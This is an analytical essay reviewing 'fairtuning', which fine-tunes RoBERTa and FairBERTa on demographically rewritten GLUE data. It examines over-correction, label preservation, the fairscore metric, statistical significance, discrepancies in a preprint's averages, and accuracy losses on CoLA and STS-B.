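There is also evidence that the over-correction in the last row of the table happens in practice. In *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried both one-sided and two-sided augmentation in pretraining. One-sided augmentation shifted their bias measures further, but sometimes so far that a link between gender and profession emerged in the opposite direction to the one in the original data. Two-sided augmentation worked better. In BERT Large, an older relative of RoBERTa, it reduced the gendered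 correlation measured on STS-B from 0.56 to 0.06 while the model's ordinary STS-B score stayed at 0.89. These results match what the arithmetic predicts, but the comparison isn't perfectly clean, because they applied the one-sided text to models that had already finished pretraining and used the two-sided text to pretrain from scratch.

Fairtuning should over-correct less than a complete two-way swap, because the perturber has more than one target to choose from. Suppose an axis has $k$ equally common attributes, and the program replaces each one with any of the other $k-1$ at random. If $p_j$ is the share of positive texts for attribute $j$, and $\bar{p}$ is the average over all attributes, some algebra gives the new share as

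$$p'_j = \bar{p} - \frac{p_j - \bar{p}}{k-1}.$$

With two attributes, an association flips at full strength, as in the example. With six, as for race, it flips at a fifth of its former strength and nearly disappears. Gender has three attributes in PANDA's scheme, so its associations would flip at half strength if "non-binary or underspecified" were as common in the data as the other two, and at nearly full strength if that attribute were rare.

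The perturber also leaves some genders unchanged. It may turn a young actress in a review into an older actress, for example, which preserves part of the original association. But if a third of the reviews in the example kept their gender, a third switched between man and woman, and a third became non-binary, each group would contain equal numbers of reviews originally about women and about men, and all three would be 60 per cent positive.

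Fairtuning could do this by luck, but it isn't designed to. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, 44 per cent of the rewrites changed somebody's gender. It is hard to tell from this figure whether the gender association shrank or reversed, since some of the other rewritten reviews presumably had no gendered words to begin with.

Discarding the originals keeps the dataset the same size, which is a good reason to do it in an experiment, though substitution would have done that too. Keeping them might not have helped anyway, because more augmented data isn't always better. *Deep Learning on a Healthy Data Diet* (Zayed, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2022) found that some examples in an augmented dataset do nothing for fairness or even harm it. Pruning both originals and swapped copies gave fairer classifiers on three datasets than full augmentation, using no more than half of the examples. However,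 that method selects which examples to keep, whereas fairtuning always discards the original.

### Associations that the model already has

This arithmetic leaves out what the classifier learned in pretraining, which affects how much correction it needs. If RoBERTa already associates women with positive reviews, data that lean the other way will counteract that association and may bring the classifier closer to neutral than balanced data could. The same data will make the bias worse if RoBERTa starts with the opposite association. FairBERTa probably needs less correction, so it is probably easier to over-correct.

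Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, demonstrated the helpful case with image classifiers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,024 photographs of faces to recognise bags under the eyes. In both the training and test sets, only 20 per cent of the photographs with eye bags showed women. The rate at which the fine-tuned classifier wrongly reported eye bags was 46 percentage points higher for men than for women. The researchers then raised the women's share in the training set and left the test set unchanged.

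| Women's share of the eye-bag photographs in training | Gap between the error rates | Quality of the classifier (AUC; 1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 46 points | 0.88 |
| 30% | 27 points | 0.88 |
| 40% | 5 points | 0.85 |

The first step had no measurable downside, and even the second had only a small one. Wang and Russakovsky conclude that training data should sometimes over-correct for a bias present in the test data. This is a reasonable defence of fairtuning's one-sided design, though, unlike in fairtuning, they deliberately chose how much to over-correct and monitored the result.

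They also found that pretrained bias matters less as the fine-tuning set grows. They compared a model first trained to classify gender with one first trained on something less related to gender. For recognising earrings, the choice of starting model stopped mattering after about 512 training images. For eye bags, a subtler feature with a stronger link to gender, this took about 4,096. We can't apply these numbers to text, but the pattern suggests that the choice between RoBERTa and FairBERTa should matter more on RTE, which has a small training set, than on QQP.

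Work on language models is less encouraging about simple rebalancing. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. They measured bias by comparing how often the classifier recognised, say, surgeons whose original biographies used "she" with how often it recognised those whose biographies used "he". Most of the bias came from the fine-tuning data. A 10 per cent increase in the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5 per cent increase in the classifier's success with women relative to men, while a large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5 per cent in that ratio.

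This seems encouraging for methods that change the fine-tuning data, though one such change had little effect. When Steed and colleagues balanced the numbers of "she" and "he" biographies in each occupation by dropping some of the more common kind, the biases before and after had a correlation of 0.94. Their explanation is that the counts were only a proxy for the real problem. Dropping biographies doesn't change the wording of those that remain, including the other words that distinguish how people write about men and women.

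Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024) got the same result with BERT in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*. They then found the 75 words in the biographies that BERT represents most like "he" and "she" and deleted them from the training data. This time the bias fell for every occupation.

Fairtuning lies between these two interventions. Unlike rebalancing, it changes sentences, replacing "he" with "she" so that the classifier is trained on the same context with a different gender. The perturber also changes "mother" to "father", whereas removing pronouns leaves "mother" as a clue to gender. But it deliberately doesn't change words that are only stereotypically female or male. A classifier can therefore learn to ignore "she" and still use these subtler clues. I expect fairtuning to affect predictions on swapped text more than the treatment of real biographies of women, which differ from men's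 in more than their pronouns.

Both teams found a weakness in deleting words when they trained classifiers to detect toxic comments. Removing comments that mention a group, such as gay people, did not stop a pretrained model from flagging harmless mentions of that group. Baksi and colleagues' classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. Their explanation is that BERT had learned the association from the web, and that training on data without the word does not remove it. Rewriting is better in this respect because it keeps the demographic words in the training data and puts them in new contexts.

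It is unclear how much starting from FairBERTa should help. Steed and colleagues found that altering RoBERTa before fine-tuning made little difference. After they removed gender information from its word representations, the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times more likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he". However, they altered a model that was already pretrained, whereas FairBERTa was pretrained on different text.

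Webster and colleagues tested something closer to FairBERTa. They found that fine-tuning on STS-B brought gendered correlations back, but less so in models pretrained on swapped text, which stayed less biased than the original BERT throughout. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) also reports lasting benefits from fine-tuning a model to reduce bias on one task before fine-tuning it normally on another. On balance, some of FairBERTa's advantage seems likely to survive fine-tuning.

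### Do the labels survive?

Fairtuning copies the label of each original text to its rewrite, so it works only if the right answer stays the same. Lu and colleagues made this assumption for coreference resolution, where it is fairly safe. GLUE's tasks are more varied, and Qian and colleagues give an example in which the assumption fails. Take the following pair from an imaginary entailment dataset:

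- Premise: "John saw his aunt."
- Hypothesis: "John saw his uncle."
- Label: not entailment.

If the program picks "aunt" and the target "man", the premise becomes "John saw his uncle." It is now identical to the hypothesis, so the right label is "entailment", but the training set still has "not entailment". Giving the perturber both sentences together doesn't prevent this, because the aunt and the uncle are different people and it is right to change only one of them. This can happen whenever a label depends on a contrast between two demographic words. The same example would also distort the fairscore, since a classifier that correctly changed its answer would look biased.

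To find out how common such cases are, the team had one expert check 25 randomly chosen rewrites from each of five tasks. The expert agreed with the original label on all 25 rewrites for each of RTE, CoLA and SST-2, on 21 for QNLI and on 20 for QQP, or 116 of 125 in total.

Qian and colleagues say that most of the nine disagreements came from noise already in the data. For example, one QNLI question asks when Alexander Dyce left his books to a museum, and the accompanying sentence is about books that John Forster left. The dataset labels this sentence as an answer, which was wrong even before the perturber changed "John" to "Jay". In QQP, which contains a surprising amount of explicit sexual content, the rewriting changed the meaning more drastically, so they advise some caution about the QQP results.

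The perfect score on CoLA is reassuring, because a single missed pronoun can make a sentence ungrammatical. Pronouns are missed mostly in long passages, and CoLA's sentences tend to be short. But a sample of 25 examples can't rule out a sizeable error rate. If 11 per cent of a task's rewrites had the wrong label, the sample would still contain none of them about one time in twenty. For QQP, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 60 to 90 per cent.

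The team left STS-B out of the check because its labels are averages of several people's ratings. Many are fractions, such as the 4.2 for the two headlines about Janet Yellen, and the team found it hard to decide whether a single expert's 4 or 5 would be close enough to confirm the label. A careless rewrite could also make an STS-B label wrong. If "Janet" became "John" in only one of the headlines, they would no longer seem to be about the same person, and the similarity score ought to fall.

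Wrong labels are unlikely to harm training much for the tasks that the expert checked. The error rate for QQP was 20 per cent (five in 25), but the perturber rewrites only about a fifth of QQP, so roughly 4 per cent of the whole training set would have a doubtful label. The same calculation for QNLI gives 5 per cent, and much of that error was already in the original data.

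## How much steadier did predictions become on each task?

Fairtuning lowered the average fairscore of all four models Qian and colleagues tested, from a mean of about 4.3 per cent to 3.5 per cent. The improvement was large on QQP, moderate on CoLA and mostly too small to distinguish from chance on SST-2 and QNLI. On RTE, fairscores got worse for three of the four models.

### The fairscore

If $C$ is the classifier, $X$ is a set of validation examples and $\tilde{x}$ is the rewritten version of $x$, the formula for the fairscore is

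$$f_S(C, X) = 100 \times \frac{|\{x \in X : C(x) \neq C(\tilde{x})\}|}{|X|}.$$

$X$ contains only examples with demographic content, so the fairscore is a percentage of those examples rather than of the whole validation set. CoLA has 1,043 validation sentences, but the perturber changed only about 476 of them. A classifier that changes its answer on 33 of those, which is 3.2 per cent of the whole set, has a fairscore of 6.9 per cent. Leaving out unchanged texts makes sense because a classifier always gives the same answer to them, so counting them would make every classifier look fairer on tasks that seldom mention people.

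The fairscore doesn't take into account whether predictions are correct. If a classifier gets ten examples right before the rewrite and wrong after it, and another ten wrong before and right after, its accuracy stays the same but the fairscore counts 20 changes. If it gives the same wrong answer on both versions of an example, the fairscore counts no change.

The fairscore also requires discrete labels, which is presumably why STS-B has none. Models output a similarity rating for that task, such as 4.2, and almost any edit would change it slightly.

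Each example gets only one random rewrite, so the fairscore estimates how often a random rewrite changes the classifier's answer. If only one of a sentence's six possible rewrites would change the answer, the test will usually miss it. The share of examples with at least one rewrite that would change the answer must therefore be at least as high as that rate, and is probably higher.

### Two earlier measures

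Researchers were changing names and observing the effect on a model's output before the fairscore existed. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took 1,000 online comments from each of four sources, replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures, and observed how the scores from a toxicity classifier and a sentiment classifier changed. The toxicity classifier gave "I hate Justin Timberlake" a score of 0.90 out of 1 and "I hate Rihanna" only 0.69.

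One of their measures, the score sensitivity for a name $n$, is the average of $f(x_n) - f(x)$ over all the comments, where $f(x)$ is the model's toxicity score for a comment and $x_n$ is the comment with that name put in. It has a sign, so it shows whether a name makes comments look more or less toxic. Some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. The fairscore has no sign, so a classifier that often changed its answer from positive to negative when men became women, and never did the reverse, could have the same fairscore as one whose changes went equally in both directions.

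Their measure of changed labels is the closest to the fairscore. Let $A$ be the set of comments that the model calls toxic before the swap and $B$ the set that it calls toxic afterwards. The label distance is

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

averaged over names. It came to between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on how high a score a comment needed to count as toxic. These numbers look much worse than fairscores of 3 to 8 per cent, but the two measures have different denominators. Imagine 100 comments, of which a model calls ten toxic. After the swap, it still calls eight of those toxic and adds two new ones. The label distance is 1 − 8/12, or 0.33, because it ignores the 88 comments that the model never called toxic. A fairscore would count four changes in 100, or 4 per cent. When one label is rare, a low fairscore can hide a large change in which texts receive it.

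Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, proposed the counterfactual token fairness gap, which uses scores and considers every possible swap. For a text $x$, it is

$$\text{gap}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\,|f(x) - f(x')|,$$

where $x'$ runs over all versions of the text with one identity word exchanged for another, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. The gap for a dataset is the average over the texts that have such versions, so it leaves out texts without demographic content, as the fairscore does. Their ordinary toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 per cent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2 per cent chance.

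A measure based on confidence scores detects changes that the fairscore leaves out. If a rewrite lowers a classifier's confidence that a review is positive from 95 per cent to 55, the fairscore doesn't count the change because the label stays the same. A drop from 51 to 49 counts in full because it changes the label. Fairtuning could therefore have made the confidence scores steadier than the fairscores suggest, or it could have moved some borderline cases away from the threshold and changed little else.

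Both teams acknowledge that some swaps should change the answer, a weakness their measures share with the fairscore. Prabhakaran's team gives the example of replacing "Hitler" with "Gandhi" in "he is like Hitler".

### The published results

The table gives the published fairscores in per cent, first after ordinary fine-tuning and then after fairtuning. Lower scores are better. The last column is calculated from the other two.

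| Model and size of pretraining text | Average of five tasks | RTE | Average of the other four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 4.25 → 3.39 | 6.45 → 6.45 | 3.7 → 2.6 |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 3.57 → 3.19 | 3.23 → 6.45 | 3.7 → 2.4 |
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 4.75 → 4.08 | 6.45 → 6.86 | 4.3 → 3.4 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 4.66 → 3.23 | 4.03 → 6.45 | 4.8 → 2.4 |

Predictions became steadier on CoLA and QQP in all four models, but none of the models improved on RTE. Without RTE, the mean reduction would be about 1.4 points instead of 0.84.

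Some of the tasks have very few rewritten examples, so percentages make these results look more precise than they are. The next table converts the larger RoBERTa's fairscores into approximate numbers of changed predictions (author's calculation from the published percentages).

| Task | Rewritten examples | Predictions changed, ordinary fine-tuning | Predictions changed, fairtuning |
|---|---|---|---|
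| SST-2 | 196 | 5 | 2 |
| RTE | 124 | 5 | 8 |
| CoLA | 476 | 33 | 18 |
| QQP | 8,288 | 630 | 267 |

On QNLI, the published averages imply that the share of changed predictions fell from about 2.2 to 1.7 per cent, or from roughly 37 to 29 out of 1,700.

On RTE, the share of predictions that changed rose from 4.03 to 6.45 per cent, a difference of three predictions. On SST-2, three fewer predictions changed. On QQP, 363 fewer changed, a reduction of 58 per cent.

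### Which changes exceed chance?

Both classifiers label the same examples, so a paired test is appropriate. It uses only the examples on which exactly one classifier changed its answer, and checks whether they split between the two classifiers more unevenly than we would expect by chance. The published percentages don't show how many such examples there are, but they do limit the possible number.

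There is no good evidence that fairtuning made the larger RoBERTa worse on RTE, where eight predictions changed after fairtuning and five after ordinary fine-tuning. If the eight include all five, the two versions of the model differ on three examples, all of them against fairtuning, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven a quarter of the time. If the two groups don't overlap, the versions differ on 13 examples, split eight to five, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven more than half of the time. The same reasoning applies to SST-2, where the probability is between 25 and 45 per cent.

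For CoLA, the probability is about 5 per cent if the two groups don't overlap, and far below 1 per cent if they overlap as much as possible. Some overlap is very likely, because sentences that are hard for one classifier will tend to be hard for the other. The improvement on CoLA is therefore probably real for this model. On QQP, chance is not a plausible explanation under any assumption.

In the other three models, the result on QQP is clear even under the least favourable version of the test. Under that version, the results on SST-2 and RTE are never clear, and on CoLA only the larger RoBERTa reaches the borderline. On QNLI, the change exceeds chance only in the smaller RoBERTa. This isolated result deserves little weight, because four models and five tasks make 20 comparisons. The evidence for CoLA is stronger, since all four models moved in the same direction.

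This test covers only the classifiers already trained, so it doesn't measure whether fairtuning the same model again from another random starting point would produce the same fairscore. On a small task like RTE, it might well not. The printed RTE score of 6.86 for the smaller RoBERTa corresponds to 8.5 changed predictions out of 124. A single run can only change a whole number of predictions, so the score presumably combines several training runs, but we can't tell from the combined score how far apart the runs were.

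The amount of training data explains some of the pattern. QQP gives a model far more rewritten examples to learn from than RTE does. But QNLI has more than ten times as much training data as CoLA, and its fairscores moved less. There was less to correct on QNLI, because whether a sentence contains the answer to a question seldom seems to depend on the gender or age of the people in it. Even after ordinary fine-tuning, the larger RoBERTa changed only about 2 per cent of its QNLI predictions.

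### How the average weights the tasks

The average fairscore gives each task equal weight, however many examples it has, so one changed prediction on RTE moves the average by 0.16 points, as much as about 67 on QQP. For the larger RoBERTa, the three extra changed predictions on RTE cancelled out roughly 200 fewer on QQP.

Across all the examples in the four tasks in the table of counts, the larger RoBERTa changed 673 of its 9,084 predictions (7.4 per cent) after ordinary fine-tuning and 295 (3.2 per cent) after fairtuning. Pooling the examples this way makes fairtuning look much better, because the pooled rate falls by more than half, while the equally weighted average falls by less than a third. But the pooled figure almost entirely reflects QQP, which supplies 91 per cent of the examples.

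The results for individual tasks are more informative than either summary figure. Equal weights are in principle better for estimating how fairtuning affects a typical new task, but five tasks are a small sample, and two of them are too small to measure well.

A fairscore also combines changes of gender, age and race in whatever proportions the perturber produced. About 28 per cent of the rewrites on QQP change race, so the improvement there could include steadier predictions when somebody's race changes. Only 9 per cent of the rewrites on CoLA change race.

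### The first preprint

In the first preprint of the paper, fairtuned models "saw a 2.8% decrease in the fairscore" on average, more than three times the published decrease of 0.84 points. The preprint covered a slightly different set of models, which included two small ones pretrained on 3 gigabytes of text and left out the FairBERTa pretrained on 160 gigabytes.

Its table of results gives each task separately. The last column below is a recalculation from the five task scores.

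| Model | CoLA | SST-2 | QQP | RTE | QNLI | Printed average | Recalculated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBERTa, 3 GB | 4.62 → 3.78 | 2.55 → 2.05 | 6.16 → 4.13 | 3.63 → 5.45 | 2.64 → 3.28 | 5.27 → 2.96 | 3.92 → 3.74 |
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 6.30 → 5.25 | 2.55 → 4.08 | 5.26 → 2.88 | 7.30 → 2.73 | 2.29 → 1.64 | 6.18 → 2.96 | 4.74 → 3.32 |
| RoBERTa, 3 GB | 7.60 → 4.62 | 2.55 → 1.53 | 7.55 → 4.16 | 4.55 → 8.18 | 2.82 → 2.64 | 6.19 → 3.99 | 5.01 → 4.23 |
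| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 6.30 → 3.15 | 4.08 → 2.55 | 7.72 → 3.45 | 8.06 → 4.84 | 2.23 → 2.35 | 5.68 → 3.27 | 5.68 → 3.27 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 6.50 → 3.60 | 2.55 → 0.41 | 7.54 → 3.12 | 4.84 → 4.84 | 2.58 → 2.52 | 4.80 → 2.41 | 4.80 → 2.90 |

Seven of the ten printed averages don't match their rows. All seven errors favour fairtuning, because the four wrong averages for fairtuned models are too low and the three for ordinary fine-tuning are too high. For the smallest FairBERTa, the printed averages show a drop of 2.31 points, but the task scores give only 0.18. Across the five models, the recalculated averages fall by 1.3 points. Even the printed ones fall by only 2.5, so the source of the 2.8 is unclear. Anyone citing the effect of fairtuning should use the published figure.

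The preprint is still a rough check on which results are stable. For the larger RoBERTa, its QQP scores are within about 0.1 of a point of the published ones, and its CoLA scores are within half a point. All five models in the preprint improved on both tasks, as did all four in the published version. This is better evidence for an effect than any single comparison, although the two versions share much of their work and so aren't independent replications.

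In the preprint, RTE improved in two models and got worse in two. The fairtuned FairBERTa with 16 gigabytes of pretraining text scored 2.73 in the preprint, the best RTE result in the table, but 6.45 in the published version. The preprint's RTE scores may also have come from different sets of examples. The percentages for the two larger RoBERTas convert to whole numbers of predictions if the total is 124, whereas those for the 3-gigabyte models and the 2.73 score fit a total of 110. All the published scores fit 124 except the one that implies half a prediction.

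### Combining rewritten pretraining with fairtuning

Qian and colleagues report that rewriting both the pretraining text and the task data has an "additive effect" in some cases. The published averages support this for the models pretrained on 16 gigabytes of text, but hardly support it for those pretrained on more.

At 16 gigabytes, RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning scored 4.75. Rewriting only the pretraining text lowered this by 0.50 points, and rewriting only the task data lowered it by 0.67. Doing both lowered it by 1.36, to 3.39, which is more than the sum of the two separate reductions (1.17).

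At 160 gigabytes, the average score was 4.66 with neither rewritten pretraining nor fairtuning. Rewritten pretraining alone lowered it by 1.09 points and fairtuning alone by 1.43, for a sum of 2.52. Using both lowered it by only 1.47, to 3.19, which is practically the same as fairtuning alone. The result is similar without the noisy RTE scores, as RoBERTa and FairBERTa both average about 2.4 on the other four tasks after fairtuning.

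One plausible explanation is that the two interventions correct the same errors. If RoBERTa changes an answer because of something it learned about the word "she", either kind of training may remove the problem, leaving nothing for the other to fix. But the same overlap should also have occurred at 16 gigabytes. The difference between the two sizes may partly reflect noise, or the fact that the team didn't train the larger RoBERTa itself.

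The comparison suggests that the benefit of pretraining on rewritten data persists after ordinary fine-tuning. Without fairtuning, FairBERTa had a lower average fairscore than RoBERTa at both sizes, even with RTE excluded. But for someone who already has a good pretrained model and a dataset the size of QQP, fairtuning achieves most of the available improvement with a tiny fraction of the compute needed to pretrain a new model.

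### The same perturber in training and testing

All these scores depend on the perturber, the program that rewrites the text. It produced both the fairtuning data and the altered validation sets used to test fairness. Fairtuned models have therefore seen this kind of rewriting during fine-tuning, while ordinarily fine-tuned models have not, although the validation examples themselves are new to both.

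The perturber always picks the most likely next token, so it may well replace many different men's names with the same few women's names. A fairtuned classifier could learn to ignore those names but still let other names affect its predictions.

Garg and colleagues tested for this problem in toxicity classifiers. They split a list of identity words into 35 for training and a smaller held-out group for testing, and compared three methods. Blindness replaces every identity word on the training list with the same placeholder. Augmentation is ordinary CDA. Logit pairing adds a weighted penalty to the loss when the model's raw scores for a text and its swapped version differ. The table shows the fairness gap on harmless comments, where 0 is perfect.

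| Method | Gap on words used in training | Gap on held-back words |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 |
| Logit pairing, strongest penalty | 0.002 | 0.076 |

Logit pairing removed nearly the whole gap on the words used in training, but only about a sixth of it on other words. Blindness removed the whole gap on the training words but did not reduce it on the others. Testing only on the training words would have made both methods look much more effective than they were.

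Augmentation is the closest of the three to fairtuning. It gained less on the familiar words, and about half of that gain carried over to the new ones. Fairtuning may transfer better because many gender rewrites change pronouns, and English has so few pronouns that the training data will include them all. Names and words for race and age are more varied, so the fairscore is more likely to overstate the gain on those. Recomputing the fairscore with rewrites by people or another program would show the size of any overstatement.

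### Changes that have nothing to do with demographics

The perturber also changes spelling and capitalisation. In the examples that Qian and colleagues published, it capitalised "i" and "march", corrected "schocking" to "shocking" and replaced the British spelling "sympathised" with "sympathized". The human workers often made such corrections too, and the perturber evidently learned from them.

RoBERTa is case-sensitive, so any of these edits could change a prediction by itself, and the fairscore would count that change as demographic bias. A fairtuned model has trained on many texts that were edited this way but kept their original labels, so it may have learned to ignore such edits, which could explain part of its advantage. On CoLA, a correction might even make an ungrammatical sentence grammatical, in which case the prediction should change.

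I expect this to be a small part of the improvement on QQP. Quora users mostly use ordinary capitals, so there is less to tidy than in the lower-case film reviews of SST-2. QQP has a more specific problem, because the expert's check of its labels suggests that some rewrites change the correct answer. Fairtuning trains the model to keep the old answer in such cases, which improves its fairscore.

### How often do harmless edits change predictions?

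Even a classifier with no demographic bias would change some of its answers, because some examples lie so close to the boundary between two labels that almost any edit can push them across it. A fairscore of 7.6 per cent would be easier to interpret if we knew how many predictions change after equally large edits that involve no demographic words, but Qian and colleagues report no such control.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) give some idea of the answer in *Beyond Accuracy*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SST-2 and QQP and made small edits to the inputs that should not change the correct answer. They ran the sentiment tests on airline tweets and counted mid-range scores as neutral.

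| Edit | Task | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a word with a synonym | QQP | 12.7% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | QQP | 12.0% |
| Change the same name in both questions | QQP | 9.4% |
| Replace neutral words with other neutral words | Sentiment | 10.2% |
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Sentiment | 3.8% |
| Change a person's name | Sentiment | 2.4% |

On both tasks, new names changed the model's predictions less often than a single typing error did. The larger RoBERTa's QQP fairscore after ordinary fine-tuning, 7.6 per cent, is also below the rate for typing errors. The comparison is rough, because the edits and the selection of examples differ, and a misspelt word may be harder for a model to process than an unfamiliar name. Still, these figures make it doubtful that most of the changed predictions counted in a fairscore reflect stereotypes about women or older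 people. Many may occur because the model is sensitive to edits of any kind.

*Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021), which presents a platform for scoring models on several qualities, had already measured both kinds of sensitivity. Two of the platform's developers, Adina Williams and Douwe Kiela, later worked on fairtuning. Its fairness test, a direct forerunner of the fairscore, replaces "he" with "they" or "James" with "Jamal" and records how often the prediction stays the same. A separate robustness test does this for typing errors and local paraphrases. On sentiment, RoBERTa kept 93.9 per cent of its predictions after demographic swaps but only 77.8 per cent after the other edits. On hate speech, the figures were closer, at 85.0 and 79.1 per cent.

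A similar robustness test on fairtuned models would help to explain the QQP result. If fairtuning reduced the effect of demographic rewrites by 58 per cent but left the effect of typing errors unchanged, the model would have learned something specific about demographic words. If it reduced both effects, it would have made the classifier steadier in general, which would also be welcome, though training on misspelt text could perhaps achieve that more simply. *Belief-Sim* (2026) makes the same general point about language models that simulate people's susceptibility to misinformation, noting that changed answers "do not uniquely measure" reliance on stereotypes.

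### A perfect score for a useless classifier

A program that labels every review "positive" never changes its answer, so it gets a fairscore of 0, the best possible. Ma and colleagues included such a program in their comparison. On sentiment, it scored a perfect 100 for both fairness and robustness, but 35.9 for performance, against RoBERTa's 73.7. FastText, an older and simpler classifier, scored 53.3 for performance but only 78.5 for fairness. The platform's default ranking gives performance half of the total weight to keep useless models from ranking at the top.

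Qian and colleagues report accuracy beside the fairscore, and none of their fairtuned models comes close to giving a constant answer. A milder lean towards one label is harder to rule out. It would give a classifier fewer opportunities to change its prediction, so the fairscore might improve while accuracy got slightly worse. The concern is greatest for CoLA, where all five models in the preprint had lower fairscores and slightly lower Matthews correlations after fairtuning. Counting how often each model labelled a sentence acceptable, before and after fairtuning, would show whether the two changes have the same cause.

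## What does it cost in accuracy on GLUE?

Fairtuning lowered the average GLUE score of each of the four models in the published comparison, by a mean of 0.69 points. Qian and colleagues nevertheless concluded that fairtuning improved fairness without reducing performance. That is correct if it means that the average loss stays below one point, and a loss that small wouldn't matter for many uses. But scores fall more on some tasks than on others, and a study of a simpler method suggests that accuracy on sentences mentioning women may fall more than the average shows.

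### The published scores

The scores below are six-task averages on the original validation sets, without any rewriting.

| Model and size of pretraining text | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fairtuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBERTa, 16 GB | 83.32 | 82.38 | −0.94 |
| RoBERTa, 16 GB | 83.26 | 82.37 | −0.89 |
| FairBERTa, 160 GB | 84.65 | 84.09 | −0.56 |
| RoBERTa, 160 GB | 84.29 | 83.91 | −0.38 |

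FairBERTa, which was pretrained on rewritten text, scored slightly higher than RoBERTa at both sizes with ordinary fine-tuning, and its predictions were also steadier. Using FairBERTa therefore gives some of the benefit without losing accuracy, whereas fairtuning seems to lower accuracy slightly.

Scores on CoLA, the grammar task, fell in every model, by 0.97 to 1.72 points. Scores on STS-B, the sentence-similarity task, also fell in every model, by 0.70 to 1.21 points. In the larger RoBERTa, these two tasks account for more than 70 per cent of the average loss. SST-2, QQP and QNLI scores changed little. The change in RTE ranged from a loss of 2.72 points to a gain of 0.30, and in models where RTE fell sharply, it accounts for much of the loss.

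One point on CoLA corresponds to roughly four or five of the 1,043 validation sentences, assuming a model labels about the right share of sentences acceptable. Each model's loss on CoLA therefore amounts to between four and eight sentences, which could easily be chance for a single model. Chance is a less likely explanation when all four models lose points, but their results aren't independent, because the models share the same validation sentences and probably the same rewritten training set.

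Fairtuning looks most worthwhile on QQP, where fairscores improved most and accuracy hardly changed. QQP also has by far the largest validation set. On CoLA, fairtuning also made predictions steadier, but it lowered the task's own score. RTE has too little data to show whether fairtuning helped or hurt.

### Possible reasons for the losses on CoLA and STS-B

Qian and colleagues don't explain why these two tasks fell, so what follows is a set of hypotheses.

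The simplest explanation is that some rewrites made the labels wrong. On CoLA, the perturber could make good sentences ungrammatical by missing pronouns, but it could also correct bad ones. In an invented example, "Mary hurt himself" is labeled "unacceptable". If the program picks "Mary" and the target "man", the perturber may write "Mark hurt himself", which is grammatical but keeps the old label. The perturber may be prone to this because BART's pretraining trained it to repair damaged text.

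The expert found no wrong labels among 25 CoLA rewrites, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule out an error rate of around 10 per cent. Since the perturber changes nearly half of CoLA, that rate would leave almost 5 per cent of the training set mislabelled, which might be enough to lower the score by a point.

CoLA scores may also fall because English grammar uses gender. To judge "Harry coughed himself into a fit", a model has to know that "himself" can refer to Harry. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (2024) reports a drop of about 3 per cent on CoLA after a different debiasing method, although SST-2 rose by 0.8 per cent. The researchers suggest that their model could no longer tell men's names from women's, and they give the sentence about Harry as an example from CoLA. Fairtuning should do less of this damage, because a correct rewrite changes the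 name and the pronoun together, so they still agree.

For STS-B, the most likely problem is a rewrite that changes how similar two sentences are, as with the aunt and the uncle in Qian and colleagues' entailment example. If two sentences differ only in whether a man or a woman plays the guitar, changing the man to a woman makes them identical, but the pair keeps its old, lower rating. Such cases could be more common on STS-B, where examples often test a small difference between two sentences. The expert check did not cover STS-B, so there is no direct evidence of how often this happens.

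Alternatively, the lost accuracy may have come from shortcuts that also happen to work on the validation sets. A classifier that stops using them will score a little lower even though it has improved. This explanation doesn't fit QQP very well, because fairtuning made predictions there much less dependent on demographic words and accuracy hardly changed, so the shortcuts can't have added much accuracy.

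Relabelling the rewritten training examples for CoLA and STS-B could separate these explanations. If models trained on the corrected labels recovered the lost points, wrong labels caused the loss. Otherwise, the loss would have to come from something the models no longer learn about gender, or from differences in style between the perturber's text and the original.

### How noisy are the scores?

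Each RTE example accounts for 0.36 points, so the largest published loss, 2.72 points, equals seven or eight examples, and the gain of 0.30 points equals about one.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) estimates the minimum detectable effect for several GLUE tasks, meaning the smallest improvement that a test set is large enough to detect reliably. For RTE's hidden test set, which has 3,000 examples, the estimate is 1.23 points. The minimum rises with the square root of the reduction in sample size, so for the 277 validation examples it would be about 4 points (author's calculation). Even that is probably too low here, because the original estimate is for models about as good as the 2020 leader, which scored 91.7. Less accurate models usually disagree with each other more often, which makes small differences harder to detect. None of the published changes on RTE reaches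 4 points.

Accuracy also varies because of randomness in training. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared runs from five random seeds, which set things like the order of the training examples. On QQP, the standard deviation of accuracy was about a quarter of a point (a variance of 0.07). On the copy of RTE in SuperGLUE, a later and harder collection of tasks, it was about 4.3 points (a variance of 18.22). On average, two runs gave the same answer on only 72 per cent of the RTE examples.

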